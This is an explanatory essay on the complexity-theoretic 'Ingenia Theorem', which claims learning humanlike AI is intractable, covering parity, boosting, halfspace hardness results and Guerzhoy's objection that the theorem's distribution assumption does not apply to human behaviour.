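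The Ingenia Theorem could therefore keep its better-than-chance standard without a tight size limit, but only under a stronger assumption than NP ⊄ BPP. Most of modern cryptography relies on that stronger assumption, and few researchers doubt it. The theorem in effect needs the size limit because it is based on NP-hardness alone, and getting the same result from NP-hardness without the limit is much harder. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that a large class of reductions cannot do it unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

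### Results from 2026

Work since the Ingenia Theorem has clarified the role of program length. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) study how closely anyone can estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts a source of data well. They describe each source by a number ℓ, which is roughly how many bits of help per example are needed to imitate the source, given unlimited computing time and random bits. For a completely random rule that assigns one bit to each x, ℓ is 1 because only that bit is missing, even though a full description of the rule would be enormous.

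They prove that estimating the shortest length to within a factor of nearly ℓ is NP-hard. The 2022 method gave only a small power of ℓ. If ℓ were a million and the small power were one tenth, the factor would rise from about 4 to nearly a million, although the shortfall from ℓ is negligible only when ℓ is very large.

Hirahara and Nanashima also give a reason to think this is close to the limit. The NP-hardness comes from a version of the problem about groups and secrets, with many rules instead of one. If an estimate may be off by a large enough constant times ℓ, that version's negative answers have a kind of short interactive proof that complexity theorists do not expect any NP-hard problem to have. This route therefore probably cannot free the Ingenia Theorem from its size limit.

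The 2026 result couldn't simply replace the 2022 one in the proof. For a given ℓ, short programs in the second case of the 2026 result may beat one half by a small margin that does not shrink as n grows. The result would therefore support a theorem about learners with a fixed advantage, such as one percentage point, but not one covering every non-negligible advantage. The better-than-chance standard in its present form still depends on the exponentially small margin in the 2022 result.

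Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) remove the restriction on length. They show that a form of learning in which the answer need not be a short program is NP-hard, if two further assumptions hold. The first is that programs can be scrambled in a very strong sense that hides how they work while preserving what they do. The second is that no system for writing logical proofs comes close to being the best possible for all statements. Both assumptions go well beyond NP ⊄ BPP. Strong cryptographic assumptions already gave grounds for thinking that this kind of learning is infeasible, so the new theorem matters less for whether Dr. Ingenia would fail than for whether NP-hardness can be the reason.

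## Parity, noisy data and boosting: when beating chance is as hard as high accuracy

In some tasks, anyone who can reach a success rate of 51 per cent can get to 99 per cent with modest extra work, so the better-than-chance standard is only slightly easier to meet than one requiring high accuracy. Parity functions, the simple rules behind Hirahara's hard instances, are the clearest example.

### A task without partial credit

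A parity function returns 1 when a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose that inputs have three bits and the hidden subset consists of the first and third. One learner guesses that only the first bit matters, and another guesses that all three do:

| Input | Truth (bits 1 and 3) | Guess: bit 1 | Guess: bits 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
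| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each guess is wrong about one bit but matches the truth on only four of the eight inputs. The same happens with longer inputs, because two different parity functions agree only when the bits that belong to just one of their subsets contain an even number of ones, which is true of exactly half of all inputs. So if all 100-bit inputs are equally likely, one of the 2^100 possible subsets scores 100 per cent and every other subset scores 50. If 50 of the bits are relevant, a learner who has found 49 of them still scores 50 per cent, the same as one who has found none.

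Many tasks are more forgiving. The majority function returns 1 if more than half of its bits are ones, and a program that reads only some of the bits can still predict it fairly well. With 101 relevant bits, the best possible success rates are:

| Bits the program reads | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 50 | 50% | about 75% |
| 100 | 50% | 96% |
| 101 | 100% | 100% |

Majority is a graded task, in which a learner can start with a small advantage and improve on it. Parity is all-or-nothing.

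A program that isn't itself a parity function can score between 50 and 100 per cent on a parity task. For example, it would score 51 per cent if it gave the right answer on a fiftieth of the inputs and guessed on the rest. But anyone who has such a program can use it to find the hidden subset. This is easiest to see if the program is right 90 per cent of the time. To find out whether bit 7 belongs to the subset, you can run the program on a random input, flip bit 7, run it again and check whether the answer changed. Both answers are right at least 80 per cent of the time, so a few dozen repetitions are enough to tell.

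At 51 per cent this simple test fails, because the two answers are too rarely right together. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a method that works for any non-negligible advantage. It produces a short list of candidate subsets, then uses fresh samples to identify the right one. The list can be short because a program can't have an advantage of 0.01 on more than 2,500 different parity functions. The method has to choose the inputs on which it gets answers. *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a solution for learners who can ask questions, and anyone who has a program can run it on any input they choose. So for parity on random inputs, any fast method of beating chance can be turned into a fast one that is right every time.

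### Algebra, statistics and noise

Gaussian elimination, which solved the bank example, can find any parity function from clean examples. With three bits, the same reasoning can be done by hand. If a learner sees 110 with output 1, 011 with output 1, and 111 with output 0, comparing the first and last examples shows that bit 3 belongs to the subset, because switching it on changed the output. The second example then shows that bit 2 does not belong, and the first shows that bit 1 does. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem*, give the underlying principle: if a new input is the sum of inputs already seen, its output must be the sum of their outputs.

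Methods that look for statistical patterns fail on the same data. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, defined a type of learner that receives no individual examples, only estimated answers to questions about probabilities, such as how often bit 3 equals the output. If the hidden subset contains two or more bits, the answer to that question is one half whether or not bit 3 is among them. More complicated questions hardly help. With 100-bit inputs and answers accurate to one part in a million, each question can rule out at most 10^12 of about 10^30 subsets, so the learner may need around 10^18 questions.

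Ordinary neural-network training has similar trouble, because each step follows an average over a batch of examples, and that average contains almost no information about a large hidden subset. A small network can compute parity if someone sets its weights by hand, but training doesn't find those weights.

Noise takes away the advantage of algebra. If one output in ten is wrong, 100 equations are all correct about once in 38,000 attempts. A computer could simply keep trying fresh batches until one worked. With 1,000 equations, the chance falls to about one in 6 × 10^45. (Small subsets are still easy to find. Only 161,700 subsets contain three of 100 bits, so a computer can test them all.)

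Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method for noisy parity that takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. This is faster than trying all 2^n subsets but still far from polynomial. Kalai, Mansour and Verbin (2008), in *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning*, achieved the same running time for arbitrary distributions and patterns of error. In 2006, Feldman and colleagues called noisy parity a "notorious open problem".

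Researchers still treat learning parity with noise as hard in 2026. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no fast algorithm can recover the hidden subset from noisy random samples. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) assumes that no fast algorithm can even produce a program whose accuracy exceeds one half by a given margin. Goldreich and Levin's method makes the two assumptions nearly equivalent, although the second sounds much stronger.

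*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) also gives evidence that the problem stays hard when errors are rare. The proof assumes that two problems about error-correcting codes are hard together in the worst case. The result covers noise rates such as 1/√n, or one wrong output in 100 when n is 10,000.

### How boosting turns weak learners into strong ones

Parity has an unusual structure, but a more general result also connects small advantages over chance with high accuracy. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a weak learner, whose programs are only slightly more accurate than guessing, can always be turned into a strong learner, which reaches any accuracy short of 100 per cent. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can if the weak learner beats chance on every distribution of inputs. Techniques for doing this are called boosting.

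The best-known technique is AdaBoost, which Schapire developed with Yoav Freund. It gives every training example the same weight and runs the weak learner to get a first program. It then raises the weights of the examples the program got wrong and lowers the rest, so that the wrong ones carry half of the total. If the first program misclassified four examples out of ten, each of those four goes from a weight of 0.1 to 0.125, and each of the other six drops to about 0.083. The first program is right exactly half the time on the new weights. The weak learner must still beat chance, so its next program has to get some of the first one's mistakes right. AdaBoost repeats this for T rounds and combines the programs in a vote that counts the more accurate ones more heavily.

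The boosting literature writes γ for the advantage. If every program has an advantage of at least γ on the weights of its own round, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong is at most

exp(−2γ²T)

The bound follows because each round multiplies the possible error by at most √(1 − 4γ²), which is never more than exp(−2γ²). For programs that are right 55 per cent of the time, γ is 0.05 and this factor is about 0.995, so each round reduces the bound by about half a per cent of its current value. The bound falls to 1 per cent after about 921 rounds. With 1,000 training examples, 1,382 rounds bring it below one in a thousand, so the vote makes no errors on them. If there are enough training examples, the vote will do almost as well on new inputs.

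Smaller advantages require more rounds, but the number grows only in proportion to 1/γ². An advantage of 1/n requires about 2.3n² rounds to reach 1 per cent error, or 2.3 million when n is 1,000. Any non-negligible advantage requires only a polynomial number of rounds.

The Ingenia Theorem is about methods that work for every distribution, so boosting applies to them. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Consider a case with two possible behaviours, only one of which is right in each situation, and suppose some program within the size limit always picks the right one. Reweighting the samples changes how common each situation is, but the perfect program is still perfect, so the method has to beat chance again in every round. After enough rounds, a vote among the resulting programs is right 99 per cent of the time. The "extremely low bar" is low for a single program, but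 requiring a method to clear it on every distribution is much closer to demanding high accuracy, so van Rooij and colleagues concede less than they appear to.

### Program length, fixed distributions and many behaviours

Boosting makes programs longer. A vote among 921 programs may be 921 times as long as the size limit K allows, and if the advantage over chance is only 1/n, that factor grows like n². Hirahara's published theorem still applies with a fixed factor such as 921 once n is large enough, but not with one that grows like n². Dr. Ingenia could therefore have a method that beats chance with programs within K and still have no accurate program of permitted length.

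A cleverer way of combining programs wouldn't always solve this. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* that for any small γ, there is a function such that on every large set of inputs, some small circuit predicts it with an advantage of γ. Yet even circuits roughly 1/γ² times as large predict that function correctly on at most 99 per cent of all inputs. For an advantage of 0.05, that factor is about 400, up to a constant. A strict size limit can therefore allow circuits that beat chance while ruling out any that exceed 99 per cent accuracy.

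Boosting can also fail when the weak learner works on only one distribution. Suppose a tenth of the situations at a crossing follow a simple rule, and the rest follow a pattern that no fast learner can predict. With two possible behaviours, a program that uses the rule where it applies and guesses elsewhere is right 55 per cent of the time. AdaBoost would shift the weight towards the unpredictable situations, where the learner can only guess, and accuracy would stay near 55 per cent. Blanc and colleagues describe smooth boosting as a partial remedy. It avoids putting too much weight on any one example, so the weak learner only has to handle distributions that are fairly evenly spread, but it still has to succeed on more than the original one.

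Human behaviour is a single distribution in Dr. Ingenia's task, so for an engineer interested only in that behaviour, the low standard is a large concession. A system that beats chance on human behaviour may be far from highly accurate, and a proof that high accuracy was infeasible would not show that beating chance was infeasible too.

Whether beating chance is enough for boosting also depends on the number of possible behaviours. Mukherjee and Schapire (2011), in *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting*, explain that with more than two possible outputs, beating random guessing on every distribution is too weak a condition for boosting. Requiring more than 50 per cent accuracy is too strict, because simple programs often fall short of it even when a vote among them can be very accurate.

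*Multiclass Boosting* (Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of the problem, which can be restated for a pedestrian at a crossing. Suppose the pedestrian should wait in situation a, walk in situation b and run in situation c. The weak learner has two programs. One waits in both a and b, the other walks in both, and both run in c. Whatever the distribution of situations, at least one program is right at least half the time, while guessing among the three behaviours is right a third of the time. But any vote between the programs gives the same answer in a and b, so it must get one of them wrong. If the three situations are equally common, the vote is right at most two thirds of the time.

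Such a learner is still of some use. Brukhim and colleagues prove that its programs can together narrow any number of possible outputs for each input to a shortlist of about 1/γ. With an advantage γ of 0.05, that is about 20. They also show that boosting works fully if the learner can beat random guessing among the outputs on any shortlist that contains the right one. The better-than-chance standard requires only that a program beat a random guess among all 2^m behaviours, so when behaviour is as varied as human conversation, beating chance may be much easier than being accurate. The proof of the Ingenia Theorem relies on cases with two behaviours, where the two are closest in difficulty.

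### Linear rules that nobody can find and everybody uses

A well-known 2006 result resembles the Ingenia Theorem but concerns a much more familiar kind of program, the halfspace, or linear rule. A halfspace adds up points for each feature of an input and compares the total with a threshold. For example, a pedestrian might add three points for a green light, subtract two if a car is near, add one if they are late, and walk if the total is at least two.

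If some linear rule fits every example, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. Feldman and colleagues and, independently, Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved that if the best linear rule is right on only 99 per cent of the examples, finding one that is right on even 51 per cent is NP-hard. The same holds for any fixed margins below 100 per cent and above 50 per cent, however small. Getting half the examples right is easy, since one can take any linear rule and reverse its answers if it does worse than that.

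The result assumes P ≠ NP, which recent advances have not refuted. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger hypothesis about the difficulty of SAT, but according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time still grows much faster than any polynomial.

Researchers have since strengthened the 2006 result. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) showed that the task is just as hard when a rule even simpler than a linear one, such as "walk if the light is green and no car is near", fits nearly all the examples. *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces using Polynomial Thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2018) showed that beating one half by a fixed margin remains NP-hard even when the learner can use curved boundaries given by polynomials of any fixed degree.

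These results still restrict the form of the answer, much as K restricts its length. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) removes that restriction. The learner may return any program that runs fast, and still no efficient method can guarantee an advantage of 1/n^c, for any fixed c, even when a nearly perfect linear rule exists. This is almost exactly the better-than-chance standard. The proof needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It assumes that no fast algorithm can distinguish a random list of parity conditions from a list where some setting of the variables satisfies almost all the conditions. If the setting satisfied all of them, Gaussian elimination could tell the two lists apart, so the hardness again depends on a small amount of error.

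People fit linear rules to imperfect data every day. Banks use them to score loan applications, and email services have long used them to catch spam. Feldman and colleagues note that simple methods such as the Perceptron, which adjusts the points after each mistake, work in practice and seem to cope with noise. Their theorem covers the case where errors fall in the most misleading places possible. Polynomial-time methods can learn linear rules when each output is instead wrong at random with a fixed probability below one half.

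The difficulty also depends on the distribution of inputs. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives an algorithm for inputs that are uniformly random strings of bits. It finds a linear rule whose error is within any chosen margin of the best possible, whatever the pattern of errors. If the learner can ask for the outputs of inputs it chooses, the running time is a polynomial in n plus a term that depends only on the margin. A version that uses only random examples is slower but still polynomial in n for any fixed margin. So if some linear rule is right 99 per cent of the time on these inputs, the algorithm can find one that is right 98 per cent of the time, whereas for arbitrary inputs it is NP-hard to find one that is right even 51 per cent of the time.

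Some difficulty remains even with well-behaved inputs, but only in gaining the last bit of accuracy. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) recounts a 2023 result for inputs whose features follow a bell curve. Under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time method can get within a given margin of the best linear rule's accuracy if that margin shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d), where d is the number of features.

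The 2006 theorem rules out a fast method that always finds linear rules that beat chance, but it doesn't imply that the linear rules in use perform at chance. Anyone can measure a spam filter's accuracy by counting its errors on new messages. Van Rooij and colleagues make a similar inference about existing AI systems, and it needs the premise that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions, which Guerzhoy questions. The success of spam filters doesn't refute that premise, since human behaviour as a whole could be far harder to learn than spam, but it does show that a method can fail to beat chance in the worst case and still be very accurate on the data that people actually have.

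## Image classification: does the standard apply to human behaviour or to every possible pattern?

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, uses image classifiers, which beat chance by a wide margin, to argue that the Ingenia Theorem is not really about human behaviour. Guerzhoy posted the objection as a preprint in November 2024. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published a version of the objection in 2026.

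### The ImageNet substitution

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The best-known test based on it has a thousand categories, and a program has to label each new photograph with the right one. In the theorem's terms, the photograph is the situation and the label is the behaviour. Encoding a thousand labels takes ten bits, which allow 1,024 strings, so a random guess is right about once in a thousand attempts.

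Guerzhoy points out that replacing human cognition with ImageNet labelling throughout the proof would not change the mathematics. The only property of the distribution D that the proof uses is that an efficient process can sample from it. If the proof shows that learning human behaviour is intractable, it should therefore show the same for learning ImageNet labelling.

Engineers have trained programs to classify the photographs in ImageNet. The 2012 classifier that van Rooij and colleagues cite trained for less than a week on two graphics cards. Its top answer was correct for about 62 per cent of test photographs, and later classifiers have passed 90 per cent. The reasoning that van Rooij and colleagues apply to today's AI systems would imply, if applied to ImageNet, that the 2012 classifier was correct about one time in a thousand.

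Guerzhoy concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the formal problem doesn't capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, the proof has a flaw, or engineers classified ImageNet even though the task is intractable. Guerzhoy considers the third a remote possibility for ImageNet and rules it out with a simpler task, telling dark images from bright ones. An image is dark if its average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can sort 1,000 labelled examples by average brightness and see where the labels change. It will then misjudge at most a few new images in a thousand.

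The brightness task also avoids two complications with ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers usually work with images of one fixed size, so they provide little evidence of how difficulty grows with image size. The 2012 classifier is also far longer than one of its input images, so it would exceed a tight size limit K. The brightness rule works for images of any size and needs only a very short program.

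Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that labelling photographs is a narrow task, whereas human thinking is domain-general (able to deal with new problems of any kind), a difference their paper emphasises. But AI-by-Learning doesn't require a system to handle more than one kind of problem, and the hard instances behind the proof are narrower than ImageNet because they consist of a single task with two possible answers.

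They also argue that engineers could not get around the theorem by learning a mind's abilities one at a time. If engineers could feasibly learn each part and join the parts, they could feasibly learn the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition as a whole, an assumption Guerzhoy disputes.

### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy traces the problem to the letter D, which has two meanings in the 2024 paper. In the informal description, D is the distribution of human behaviour, so Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works for that one distribution. In the formal problem, D is an input that can vary, and the appendix requires the method to succeed on every distribution that an efficient process can sample.

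The proof needs the standard to apply to every possible pattern. It assumes that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method and runs that method on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, such as Hirahara's encrypted shares. A method that works for every distribution must work on these samples, but one that works only for human behaviour may fail on them, because nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar. If it fails, it doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof reaches no contradiction.

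Guerzhoy therefore accepts that the proof works if D can be any efficiently sampled distribution. But the problem is then the general one of learning an efficient rule from examples, so the name "AI-by-Learning" is misleading, and computer scientists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some efficient rules are infeasible to learn. The name fits if D is the distribution of human behaviour, but nobody has proved that this version of the problem is hard, so Guerzhoy rejects the conclusion about people.

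According to the theorem, every feasible method fails on some distribution, which may differ from method to method, but the conclusion about AI requires every feasible method to fail on the same distribution, that of human behaviour. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as the lack of a key that opens every door in a city doesn't mean that any particular door has no key.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard to solve because SAT is hard in general. The formula might be one of the easy ones, with only two variables in each condition. If one condition is "x or y", setting x to false forces y to be true, which may force a third variable, and so on. A program can follow these consequences instead of searching through every combination.

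There is also a technical reason why van Rooij and colleagues could not have proved their theorem about human behaviour alone. They assume that some program produces human behaviour. A learning method could ignore its samples and print that program. If the program fits within K, this method is fast and always meets the standard. Nobody knows how to write it, but a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists. So under the paper's assumptions, the distribution of human behaviour alone is not intractable to learn.

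A theorem of this kind therefore has to cover a family of distributions. To support a conclusion about people, that family would have to be much narrower than "everything that can be sampled efficiently". It might include only distributions compatible with what scientists know about human behaviour, but nobody has defined such a family precisely enough for a proof.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that a coherent claim about AGI has to specify a distribution of tasks or limit which distributions count. It considers a finite list of tasks and every way of weighting them. An agent's lowest average score across these weightings equals its score on its worst task, because one weighting puts all the weight on that task. An agent that scores 0.95 on 999 tasks and zero on one more therefore has a lowest average score of zero.

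### A low pass mark on a harder exam

AI-by-Learning requires very little accuracy, but the method has to achieve it on every distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues presented the better-than-chance standard as a concession to the engineer, but a lower accuracy requirement only makes the task easier if the range of distributions stays the same.

Suppose each situation has two possible behaviours, one of which is right, so that chance is 50 per cent. One method produces programs that are right 95 per cent of the time on human behaviour but does no better than chance on Hirahara's encrypted data. Another produces programs that are right 51 per cent of the time on every distribution for which a good short program exists. Only the second method passes AI-by-Learning, although an engineer who wanted a humanlike program would choose the first.

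The second method would be a much greater mathematical achievement, because it could solve NP-hard problems. The theorem gives good reason to think that nobody will ever find it, but no reason to think that the first method is impossible.

This is why Guerzhoy denies that the theorem provides a lower bound on the difficulty of building humanlike AI. Lowering the required accuracy makes the formal task easier than the real one, but requiring it to cover all distributions, rather than just human behaviour, makes it harder. Anyone who could learn every distribution could also learn human behaviour, provided that an efficient process can sample it, but someone who could learn human behaviour couldn't necessarily learn every distribution. Guerzhoy claims only that the 2024 proof doesn't settle whether human behaviour is learnable.

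### What "humanlike" would have to mean

One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks this is conceptually possible but would first require an exact definition of "humanlike". A reduction to a problem about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of that behaviour, and the 2024 paper describes it only in words, as what humans may do in different situations.

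The better-than-chance standard specifies how often a program must choose a behaviour from B_s, but not which behaviours belong to B_s. At a pedestrian crossing, one person in a million might turn back for no apparent reason. Whether turning back is a suitable behaviour depends on whose behaviour counts and how rare a suitable behaviour can be. The proof doesn't require an answer to these questions, because its situations and behaviours come from Perfect-vs-Chance.

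The evidence suggests that human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where people's moves follow the rules of the game. If a move is encoded as a starting square and a destination, there are 4,096 combinations. Suppose 30 are legal in some position and people might play five of those. A random combination is suitable about 0.12 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for a random legal move. A program that used only the rules of chess would therefore beat chance by a wide margin. The situations people respond to also have structure. For example, neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to resemble each other, so most random arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph.

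One could reply that human behaviour is varied enough to be "almost" arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this would be highly interesting, but that the 2024 paper doesn't contain one.

### Efficient sampling and built-in assumptions

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and colleagues attach importance to a restriction on D, which is that the learner has to handle only distributions that an efficient process can sample. This restriction can make learning easier. Some classes of rules would take an exponential number of examples to learn in general, but a fast method can learn them when the examples come from an efficient process. The restriction is also natural if human thinking is an efficient computation, since human behaviour then meets it.

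Guerzhoy answers that the restriction is still far too broad. An efficient process can produce gibberish that no person would write. It can also compute a cryptographic hash function, which quickly turns any input into a scrambled output that is extremely hard to reverse. Hirahara's encrypted shares are also easy to produce, because the process that produces them has the keys. The restriction allows human behaviour to be one of the distributions in the theorem, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

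Another defence is that Dr. Ingenia doesn't know in advance what structure human behaviour has, and so needs a method that would work for any structure. Van Rooij and colleagues make a related point, that anyone who claims AGI is inevitable has to prove that a feasible procedure exists and that the engineers have it.

Guerzhoy answers that every learning method makes assumptions, called its inductive bias, about the patterns it will meet. These assumptions are unavoidable because examples alone don't determine what happens in new cases. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible patterns. Some methods can still be much better than others for a particular pattern.

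The 2012 ImageNet classifier is a convolutional neural network, which detects the same small features everywhere in an image. Its first layer has 96 detectors, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and applied at about 3,000 positions. Because the detectors are reused, this layer has only about 35,000 adjustable weights. A layer of the same size with a separate weight for every connection would have about 44 billion. The design relies on nearby pixels being related and on features such as edges being able to appear anywhere. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the images would contain just as much information, but the network would have much more trouble learning because its design would no longer suit them.

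The engineers who built this network had no proof that it would succeed, and didn't need one. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, and accepts that people may never find a suitable inductive bias for it. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove impossibility. Guerzhoy, citing David Hume, adds that whether learning from experience works depends on what the universe is like. Showing that it can't work for human behaviour would require evidence about the actual world.

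### People with pen and paper

Human behaviour might also contain hard patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people can in principle compute anything a computer can, "aided by pen and paper". If so, people could carry out the calculations that make learning infeasible, such as encrypting a message by hand, and the results would be part of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy doubts that this rescues the proof. People have limited working memory, so they need to write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. If the data include those steps, the calculation may be much easier to learn. Otherwise, the problem may be hard for the uninteresting reason that the learner lacks information it needs. Similarly, a one-time pad encrypts a message using a secret list of random numbers as long as the message, and no learner can predict the encrypted text without seeing that list.

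Guerzhoy also questions whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may only carry out algorithms that somebody has already described, or close variations on them. If code for these algorithms is in the training data, learning them is very likely feasible. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has written code that reproduces human behaviour in general.

Even if some human behaviour is impossible to predict, the better-than-chance standard makes it hard to use that fact in a proof. The standard averages over all situations, so a program can pass by being right in one situation out of a hundred and guessing in the rest, as long as that share doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer.

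To show that feasible methods cannot meet the standard for human behaviour, one would therefore have to show that they can learn almost nothing useful about almost all of it, not just that it contains a few hard patterns. Such a low standard makes the theorem stronger as mathematics, but it also makes it much less plausible that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

### A wider debate about language models

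Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. The June 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest repeats the theorem's conclusion without discussing the objection in its main text.

Guerzhoy has since placed the theorem among other sceptical arguments about AI. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes five claims about why language models might never produce language at a human level:

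- No computer could do it.
- A computer could do it, but only with an infeasible amount of computation.
- An efficient program could do it, but a language model could not learn to from a feasible amount of data.
- Language models cannot represent what is needed.
- Human language is not a computation at all.

Guerzhoy calls the argument of van Rooij and colleagues a "paradigmatic example" of the third claim, about learning, and finds that a surprising number of other sceptical arguments also reduce to that claim. The classification fits the argument in general, but in the instances behind the proof, the main obstacle is the computation needed to find a program that fits the data, rather than the amount of data. With a size limit of 21,000 bits, about 1.5 million examples are enough to make it very likely that any permitted program that fits them all will be right on at least 99 per cent of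 new cases.

Guerzhoy still rejects the proof but credits van Rooij and colleagues for stating their argument formally, because this made it possible to find the exact step that fails.

Guerzhoy also asks whether sceptics are entitled to assume P ≠ NP. People are physical organisms, and physical processes on Earth produced them. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable whenever P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP, although few complexity theorists share that doubt.

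This argument works only against people who think that producing such creatures is itself intractable. A simpler explanation, from Guerzhoy's earlier objection, is that what happened on Earth was an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. Evolution also had no samples of human behaviour to learn from, so its success is weak evidence about the difficulty of Dr. Ingenia's task.

Children are a closer comparison because they learn to behave like people by observing those around them, with the help of inherited biases and the chance to ask questions. If human learning is a feasible computation, the Ingenia Theorem applies to it too. There must then be distributions that a child could not learn, so children would fail AI-by-Learning even though they become humanlike.

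## A program with one reply: passing the standard without being humanlike

Guerzhoy's objection does not settle whether human behaviour is hard to learn. Human behaviour is probably easy to learn to the accuracy the theorem requires, because a program can pass the better-than-chance standard while ignoring the situation.

A program that answers everything with "I don't know" can do better than chance. If each behaviour is a 20-bit string, there are 1,048,576 possible replies. If ten of them are suitable in each situation, a random guess succeeds about 0.00001 of the time. If "I don't know" suits 5 per cent of situations, the program's success rate is 0.05, more than 5,000 times the chance level. Its advantage, the difference between the two rates, is about 0.04999.

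The 5 per cent figure is an assumption, but the program could pass with far less. If the required advantage is 1/n and situations are 1,000 bits long, a reply that suits one situation in 990 is enough. The true figure may also be much higher than 5 per cent. Van Rooij and colleagues define suitable behaviours as those that humans "may display", and somebody might say "I don't know" in reply to almost anything, even a question about their own name. On that reading, a single reply could suit close to 100 per cent of situations.

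### Why the best fixed reply usually beats chance

The same thing happens for almost any pattern of behaviour, and this follows from the definitions in the 2024 paper. Suppose four situations at the pedestrian crossing are equally common, and two of the four behaviours are suitable in each:

| Situation | Wait | Walk | Run | Turn back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, no car | no | yes | yes | no |
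| Green light, car near | yes | yes | no | no |
| Red light, no car | yes | yes | no | no |
| Red light, car near | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share of situations suited | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

Every situation has two suitable behaviours, so the shares in the bottom row add up to 200 per cent. The average across the four behaviours is therefore 50 per cent, which is the chance level. Walking and waiting are both above average, and a program that always waits beats chance by 25 percentage points.

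In general, let q(b) be the probability that behaviour b is suitable in a situation drawn from D. A program that always returns b has a success rate of exactly q(b). If every situation has k suitable behaviours, adding up q(b) over all the behaviours counts each situation k times. The sum is therefore k, and

average of q(b) = k/|B|

This is the chance level. The values of q(b) cannot all be below their own average, so the best fixed reply does at least as well as a random guess. It does no better only if every behaviour is suitable equally often. (If the number of suitable behaviours varies between situations, the same argument works with the average number in place of k.)

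The best fixed reply fails the standard only if it beats the chance level by less than ε(n). The other replies' shares then cannot be far below the average, because the amounts above and below the average must cancel out. With 20-bit behaviours, if no share is more than a trillionth above the average, none can be more than about a millionth below it. The best fixed reply therefore passes unless all behaviours are suitable almost equally often.

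### Finding the reply

Dr. Ingenia can usually find a passing reply by counting how often each reply appears in the samples. People give a reply only where it is suitable, so one that makes up 1 per cent of the samples must suit at least 1 per cent of situations. In the 20-bit example, that is about 1,000 times the chance level, and a few thousand samples are enough to find such a reply. Dr. Ingenia then writes a program that always returns the most frequent reply. The program consists of 20 bits and an instruction to print them, so it fits within any but the smallest size limit K.

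Counting is guaranteed to work if the most frequent behaviour's share of the samples exceeds the chance level by at least ε(n). It can fail when the chance level is high, because the samples record only what people did, not what else would have been suitable. Suppose running is suitable in 40 per cent of situations at a crossing, and people always run when it is. Waiting is suitable in 90 per cent of situations, but people wait in only 30 per cent. If the chance level is 50 per cent, counting picks running, which scores 40 per cent and fails, even though waiting would score 90 per cent and pass.

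Even then, Dr. Ingenia could choose a behaviour at random and write a program that always returns it. With four behaviours, this produces the best fixed reply a quarter of the time, and with 20-bit behaviours about once in a million. Because m is fixed, this probability doesn't shrink as situations get longer, so it is non-negligible. A method that draws no samples can therefore solve AI-by-Learning on any distribution where a fixed reply passes, if the required δ(n) is small enough.

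Van Rooij and colleagues say they exclude "classes of trivial algorithms", but this only requires the programming language to be rich enough and doesn't exclude individual programs. A language that can express neural networks can also express one whose connection weights are all zero, which gives the same output for every input. Van Rooij and colleagues mention productivity, people's ability to produce endlessly many different thoughts and sentences, as a reason to prefer an even richer language. But the program that Dr. Ingenia writes in that language doesn't need this ability.

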